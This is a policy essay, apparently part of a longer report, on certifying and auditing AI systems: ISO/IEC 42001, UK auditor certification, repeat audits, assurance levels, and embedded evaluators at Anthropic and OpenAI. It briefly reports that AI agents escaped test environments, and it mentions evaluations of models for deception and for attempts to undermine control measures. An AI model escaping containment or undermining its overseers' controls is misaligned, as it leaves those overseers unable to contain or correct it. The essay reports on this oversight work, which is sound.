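The opposite view is that good management matters most when measurement is weak. A builder can ignore how a steelworks is run because he can test a sample of the steel, but a buyer who can't test the product has to rely more on how carefully the seller works. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company that uses such standards, told CEPA that they "gave us structure" for managing risk, data security and privacy, while rigid laws struggle to keep up with the technology.

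Suppose the supplier's April model misses two more fractures a week than the old one, and no test before release revealed this. A supplier that reads hospitals' complaints every week, and has a manager with the authority to withdraw a model, might act after four weeks, when the model has missed eight extra fractures. A supplier that waits for its yearly review might take 40 weeks, by which time the model has missed 80. Patients are much better off with the first supplier, even though neither supplier predicted how the model would behave.

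This is a convincing case for good management, but a weaker one for certificates. When nobody can measure results, an auditor has more trouble distinguishing a company that investigates complaints from one that only files them. Aravind and Christmann had a measure of performance, so they could show that thorough implementation of the environmental standard was associated with better performance. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for ISO/IEC 42001. Fracture detectors would be a good place to start, since researchers could count the fractures each supplier's models missed and the weeks the supplier took to respond.

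## What would make AI certification worth relying on?

The proposal with the best evidence is to have someone the client did not choose repeat a random sample of a certifier's audits. Most reformers have instead started with the skills of the people who assess AI. Those skills matter, but a skilled auditor can still be lenient, and even an honest auditor may have assessed a model that the supplier has since replaced.

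### Britain starts with the auditors

Britain's AI assurance market had more than 520 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Certificates of skill in this work already existed, but the government found it difficult to establish their quality, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. A hospital would therefore have found it about as hard to judge an AI auditor's skill as a consultant's.

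The government considered three ways to improve matters.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Certify professionals | An auditor proves her skills and joins a register | Nobody had agreed which skills the work needs |
| Certify processes | A firm's method for bias audits earns a quality mark | Good practice was still changing, and certification can be slow and expensive |
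| Accredit firms | UKAS confirms that a firm is competent and impartial | Few suitable standards existed |

The government decided to start with professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options. Certifying a process might suggest a consensus that did not exist, and make it harder for a firm to switch to a better method. The government also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

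These are good reasons to delay the other options, but they don't show that certifying people will work. Personal certificates in earlier booms helped some holders find jobs, but there was little evidence that holders did those jobs better. The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulator for the profession straight away, and it wants to define the necessary skills before anyone designs a certificate. It also left certificates for AI products out of the plan, so even if all three options succeeded, the hospital would know more about the people who assessed its fracture detector, but the detector itself would still not be certified.

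A consortium to do this work, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, launched in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year it has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills needed for different assurance jobs, and map the information auditors need from their clients. A professional certificate could follow, probably for AI auditors first.

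Agreeing on what information auditors need may be the most useful of these tasks. Assurance firms told the government that they often can't get the information they need, because clients worry about commercial secrets or don't know what is safe to share. With an agreed list, an auditor could report that a client had refused to provide a standard item, such as the training data. A voluntary code of ethics is easy to introduce, but it gives nobody the power to punish an auditor who ignores it.

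techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. It speaks for companies that build, buy and use AI, so some of the companies that auditors will examine can influence what they will have to hand over.

### Exams with planted faults

Research done for the government with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their own AI auditors, partly because the available courses are of little practical use. An examiner could set a practical task, as Red Hat and Cisco do, instead of another multiple-choice exam, which would do little to fix this. Candidates might receive the complete file on an AI model that reads X-rays, with several faults planted in it, such as test images that also appeared in the training data.

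A test with several planted faults can identify competent auditors much more reliably than a test with one. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are competent, and that competent candidates find any given fault 80% of the time while others find it 40% of the time. If the file contains one fault, 24 competent candidates and 28 others will find it, so only 46% of those who pass are competent. If the file contains five independent faults and candidates must find at least four, about 22 competent candidates and six others will pass, so 78% of those who pass are competent.

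The harder exam has drawbacks. Eight competent candidates fail it, and the examiner has to keep writing new files because people will describe the old ones online. It also tests only whether candidates can find faults, not whether they will report them against a client's wishes.

### Who checks the certifiers?

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know. BSI (2025) presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and noted that AI developers themselves sell many of the assurance services in Britain. BSI competes with those providers, but its worry is reasonable. Without common rules, one certifier could send an AI specialist for a week and another a generalist for a day, and both clients would receive similar certificates.

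Somebody still has to check that certifiers follow the standard. In September 2025 UKAS was running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and its staff were watching auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. The first seven certifiers, including BSI, were close to finishing, and 12 more were in progress. BSI had already certified companies, including KPMG's Australian firm, so a buyer who wants to rely on UKAS's judgement would need to check whether a certificate was issued before the certifier was accredited.

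Accreditation works better against incompetence than against leniency, because auditors know when UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is observing them, and clients still pay their certifiers. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of auditors' pollution readings without warning. False reports fell sharply, though three other rules changed at the same time.

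An accreditor could try something similar by having a second team repeat 5% of audits each year. If an audit costs £10,000 and all clients share the expense, each would pay an extra £500. In the earlier example of a certifier tempted to pass a bad client, a 5% yearly chance of a recheck was enough to make leniency unprofitable on average.

Repeating an AI audit is harder than repeating a smoke reading, though. A team that arrives in May can't test the X-ray supplier's March model if the supplier has deleted it. The supplier would have to keep every released model, with its settings and test results, for about a year. The second team should also choose its own sample of records, or it may only confirm that the first team correctly read the same tidy set of records.

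At even lower cost, accreditors could require every certifier to publish how many applicants failed each year, how many certificates it withdrew, and how many clients left for another certifier. Suppose each company has an independent 5% chance of deserving to lose its certificate in a given year. The chance that none of a certifier's 100 clients deserves it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. A certifier of that size that never withdraws a certificate would need to explain why.

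A low failure rate might have a good explanation. Companies that expect to fail may not apply, and those that fail a trial audit can fix the problem before the real one. A certifier could also improve its figures by letting bad clients resign quietly, so the number of departures matters too. An accreditor couldn't prove from these figures that a certifier is lenient, but could use them to decide whose audits to repeat first.

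### A common method

Repeat audits are easier to interpret if both teams use the same method. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that covers both how an organisation built an AI system and how well the system works. The assessor first establishes who was responsible for each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring. They then interview those people, examine the data and test results, score the system against a table of good practices, and write a report with recommendations.

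The researchers tried this method on a document-labelling tool at a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They concluded that the method was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. But they also concluded that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

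The results are encouraging, but the test was small. The researchers applied their own method, so the trials don't show how well a certifier with a deadline and a paying client would use it. The researchers also don't claim to have shown that better procedures cause better results, which would take larger and longer studies.

A useful next step would be to have two teams assess the same systems separately. Their rate of agreement could be high even if neither team had learned anything about them. If each team fails 10% of systems at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A study that found 85% agreement would therefore be weak evidence that the method works.

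### Levels of assurance, and findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Under the proposal, auditors would see confidential information and judge the whole company as well as its models. Several authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies and could sell or perform such audits. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

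Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors test one system from outside and see a few internal documents | Glaring problems. Auditors mostly take the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors see part of the system's inner workings, read internal records and interview staff | Careless practices, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
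| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

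ISO/IEC 42001 certificates look much the same whether the auditor spent three days or three weeks on the company. A stated level would help with this weakness. It would also discourage buyers from reading too much into a narrow audit, a kind of mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor may correctly find that a company's public product is well controlled, while an internal version with fewer safeguards poses most of the risk. The test environments from which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents escaped may have been a gap of this kind.

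The proposal also deals with certificates that stay in force after the system has changed. Every finding would list the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed, the finding would no longer be valid until an auditor re-examined it. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in between. The X-ray supplier's March finding would lapse in April, when the supplier replaced the model, and the hospital would know to ask for new tests.

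Deciding which changes should require a new review is hard. Suppose the supplier makes 50 changes a year and an auditor needs two days to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 days. Reviewing only the four model replacements would take eight, but would miss a small change to the software that prepares the images, which might affect the detector just as much. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI. Until there is, suppliers and auditors will have to negotiate one, and suppliers may be able to get a lenient one because they pay the auditors.

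### An overseer for auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the American accountants who audit listed companies. Congress created it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used its accounts to hide large debts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. It would inspect audits, fine auditors, revoke their accreditation, and write standards subject to a government's final approval.

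One inspection method the paper suggests is to have a second auditor with the same access repeat the audit. That would go further than peer review of SOC 2 reports, which involves no retesting. But the paper also notes that financial auditors have continued to struggle with conflicts of interest since the reforms that created the PCAOB, so even if AI auditors had an overseer, who pays them would still need to change.

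Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors in tiers. Every auditor would need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biological risks, and firms could gain accreditation partly through their qualified staff. A buyer would learn more from these endorsements than from one general certificate, because an auditor who is good at checking management records may not know how to assess whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

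Liability is another way to make false certificates expensive for certifiers, but a small certifier might go bankrupt without paying a large claim in full. Compulsory insurance would solve part of that problem, since the insurer could pay the buyers and charge careless certifiers higher premiums.

Auditors may also face too much liability. They are usually far smaller than the companies they examine, and Brundage and colleagues fear that they will refuse to audit the riskiest systems. A developer whose share price falls after a bad report could sue the auditor even if the report was honest. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided this doesn't create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. A sensible rule would not protect careless reports, including those that favour the client, and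 courts would need some time to work out which reports deserve protection.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside assessors to work inside their companies. These assessors don't issue certificates, but the arrangements are an early test of whether developers will give outsiders the access that stronger audits require.

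Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outside testers often saw a model only shortly before release, but some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and benefits if developers accept this argument, but the escapes from test environments make it convincing.

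Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

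METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Funding assessors this way removes the most obvious problem with having clients pay for their own assessments, but it may be hard to copy because few funders will pay for a management audit of an X-ray supplier.

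METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) began on 12 August and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The report states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

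METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which conclusions depended on the redacted material. This is much better than removing material without telling readers. But readers can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement, just as a hospital has to trust the accountant who signs a SOC 2 report.

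Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and that its social ties with AI companies would concern an accountant. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have such ties. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the details, and METR's willingness to publicise the redactions counts against the view that it is simply compliant. But the point about authority still holds, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors the way Anthropic could dismiss METR.

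OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

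Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

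Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a bad result, but a customer or regulator who reads the public report won't learn whether there was one.

Apollo's team of six has a longer period, four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is looking for signs that models try to undermine the measures OpenAI uses to control them. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.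 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He also says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That is fine as long as nobody presents it as an independent audit, but a customer who sees Goodfire on a list of assessors may not notice whether it is advising the developer or providing assurance to the public.

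### Cost, scarce experts and control

The X-ray supplier could not pay $300,000 for an audit, but Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers only developers whose systems are within about a year of the most advanced. Certifying processes is a smaller remedy, though ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) warns that it could put smaller assurance providers at a disadvantage. ICAEW represents accountants, many of whom work for large firms that could afford certification. It also suggests that assurance providers could use an existing accounting standard, ISAE 3000. This would save some of the work of inventing a new one, but ICAEW accepts that people disagree about whether ISAE 3000 is enough.

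Buyers could share the cost of testing. If 40 hospitals each paid £2,500, they could commission a £100,000 test of the fracture detector on scans from several of them. The hospitals would choose the tester, so the supplier could not pick a lenient one. The main difficulty is that a hospital might refuse to contribute and hope to read the results anyway. A national health service that buys for many hospitals could avoid this by paying for the test itself.

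More funding can't quickly produce more experts. METR has agreed to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many people who understand leading AI systems own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let specialists with conflicts of interest help with narrow tasks if they disclose those interests. They also suggest training academic researchers to work on audits part-time. Strict accreditation could worsen the shortage of experts at first, so they would let unaccredited people do technical work under an accredited lead.

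Detailed standards are also risky when nobody yet knows which tests work. An early standard could oblige auditors to keep using a test that no longer works for newer models. But if a standard is vague, a company can look for an auditor who interprets it leniently. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the goals, letting the methods change, and having auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. An auditor could then use a new test every year but could not lower the pass mark after a client failed.

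The largest AI companies will probably strongly influence whatever standards emerge, because they have the most experts and control access to the most advanced systems. Google and Microsoft each take part in 10 of the 18 AI security initiatives that Zenity mapped. To limit this influence, Brundage and colleagues want the overseer to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it.

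Governments could also use their purchases to strengthen auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits at a stated level before a government buys AI for health or defence. A developer that wanted the contract would then have a reason to admit auditors it would otherwise keep out. But the government has to be willing to refuse a product that falls short, and FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft shows how hard refusing becomes once many agencies depend on the product.
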